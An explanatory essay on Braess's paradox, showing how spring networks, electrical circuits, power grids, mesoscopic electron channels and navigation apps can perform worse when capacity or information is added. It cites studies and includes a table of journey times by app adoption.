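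Each spring stretches by one metre per newton and has no length when unloaded. The weight pulls with half a newton. At first the springs hang one below the other, so each carries the full load and stretches by 1/2 metre. The weight hangs 1/2 + 3/8 + 1/2 = 1 3/8 metres below the support. Both safety strings are slack because each is longer than the 7/8-metre gap it spans.

Cutting the linking string makes the safety strings taut. The springs now hang side by side, each with its own safety string, and each carries half the load. Each spring stretches by only 1/4 metre, so the weight comes to rest 1 + 1/4 metres below the support, 1/8 of a metre higher than before.

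In the equivalent road network, force corresponds to traffic and length to travel time. The springs correspond to links that slow down as traffic increases, the safety strings to links with a fixed delay, and the linking string to the cross-link. The correspondence is exact because forces balance at every joint, just as traffic in equals traffic out at every junction, and all taut paths between two points have the same length, just as all used routes take the same time. If the load is one newton and the linking string has no length, the weight hangs 2 metres down before the string is cut and 3/2 metres down afterwards. These numbers match the journey times with and without the cross-link in the simplified Braess network that reaches the 4/3 bound.

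Cohen and Horowitz also describe an electrical version, in which resistors replace the springs, and Zener diodes, which hold a fixed voltage, replace the strings. The diodes are necessary because a network of ordinary resistors alone cannot show the effect. Similarly, when every delay is proportional to traffic, selfish routing is optimal, so the paradox cannot occur.

In a power grid, all the generators and motors have to turn in step. *Braess's paradox in oscillator networks, desynchronization and power outage* (Witthaut and Timme, 2012) showed in a model that adding a line can make this impossible. The power on a line depends on how far the machine at one end lags behind the one at the other, and these lags must cancel out around any loop of lines. A new line creates new loops, which may force more power onto lines that are already full. Witthaut and Timme tested 20 new lines in a model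 with the layout of the British grid. Two raised the line capacity the grid needed to stay in step, seven lowered it and 11 made no difference.

Schäfer, Pesch and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Braess' Paradox in power grids*, built a small alternating-current grid in a laboratory, with two generators and two motors. Upgrading one line reduced the load on a neighbouring line but increased it on a more distant line that was already the most heavily loaded. They avoided pushing the grid to failure, which would have destroyed the equipment. In their simulations of Germany's planned grid extensions, a new direct-current link from Emden to the Ruhr would overload an existing line near Emden unless the operators upgraded that line first. They define the paradox more broadly than Braess did, since an overloaded line endangers a grid but is not the same as a longer journey for every user.

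The smallest example is a network of semiconductor channels about a micrometre across, cooled to 4.2 degrees above absolute zero. *Transport inefficiency in branched-out mesoscopic networks* (Pala, Baltazar and colleagues, 2011) reports simulations in which adding a third channel cut the current by more than 10%. In the experiment, squeezing the middle channel with a charged needle raised conductance by roughly 0.25%. The cause is unsettled. Pala and colleagues rule out interference between electron waves because the simulated effect persisted at different electron energies, but *Braess paradox at the mesoscopic scale* (Sousa, Chaves and colleagues, 2013) attributes a similar effect in its own model to quantum scattering and interference.

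Spring and electrical networks share the mathematics of Braess's paradox. They prove that extra capacity can make a network perform worse, and springs show this more precisely than any road study can. But springs and electrons have no incentives, so these cases are not evidence of how drivers or software will behave. Tolls can't work on them either, so engineers have to change the network or control it directly. In a model grid in *Curing Braess' Paradox by Secondary Control in Power Grids* (2018), adding a controller at every node prevented the paradox.

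### Navigation apps

Navigation apps choose routes on behalf of many drivers at once. They also tell drivers about unfamiliar roads, which can have the same effect as building those roads. Suppose the cross-link in Braess's network is already open, but only drivers with an app know about it. With six units of traffic, the spread of the app changes journey times as follows.

| Drivers with the app | Journey with the app | Journey without it | Average |
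|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 83 | 83 |
| 10% | 76.6 | 85.7 | 84.8 |
| 20% | 83.2 | 88.4 | 87.4 |
| 30% | 89.8 | 91.1 | 90.7 |
| A third or more | 92 | 92 | 92 |

The app's first users save time but slow everybody else down. Once about a fifth of drivers have the app, even its users take longer than they did before it existed. They are still faster than drivers without it, so no user has a reason to delete it. Daron Acemoglu and colleagues study such cases, in which users told of more routes end up with longer journeys, under the name informational Braess's paradox. As with a new road, the effect depends on how much traffic there is. In light traffic, telling everybody about the cross-link would shorten every journey.

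Information about current conditions can do similar harm. *An experimental study of the Online Information Paradox* tested a network on which theory predicted that drivers would do worse if they received updates during the trip. The paradox appeared in 11 of 12 groups, each with 12 paid participants. *Braess' paradox in the age of traffic information* (2020) finds that Braess's paradox can persist when drivers use traffic information to choose their routes.

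Giving drivers more information about each other doesn't seem to prevent the paradox either. Gisches and Rapoport told players in half their groups how many people had used every link and what each had paid, and told the rest only about their own route. Choices converged to the costly equilibrium in both conditions. In principle, the fully informed players could have tacitly agreed to avoid the new links and punished anyone who used them, but they did not.

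There is also a good case that apps reduce congestion. All the calculations above assume that drivers without an app already know the best of their usual routes, but the evidence from the Singapore students suggests that many do not. An app could save slow travellers several minutes each by moving them onto routes their neighbours already used, if those routes had room. The language-model agents that Ezaki and colleagues tested had even more to gain from leaving their crowded road. Apps help when drivers are stuck in a pattern worse than equilibrium but do harm when they lead drivers from a good pattern to a bad equilibrium, and a city can contain both situations at once.

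An app with a large share of the traffic could also aim for the social optimum. But it would have the same difficulty as the planner who controls half of Braess's drivers, because its customers would get slower journeys than everybody else, and they could switch to a rival. Competition therefore pushes each app to offer every user the quickest available route, which is selfish routing.
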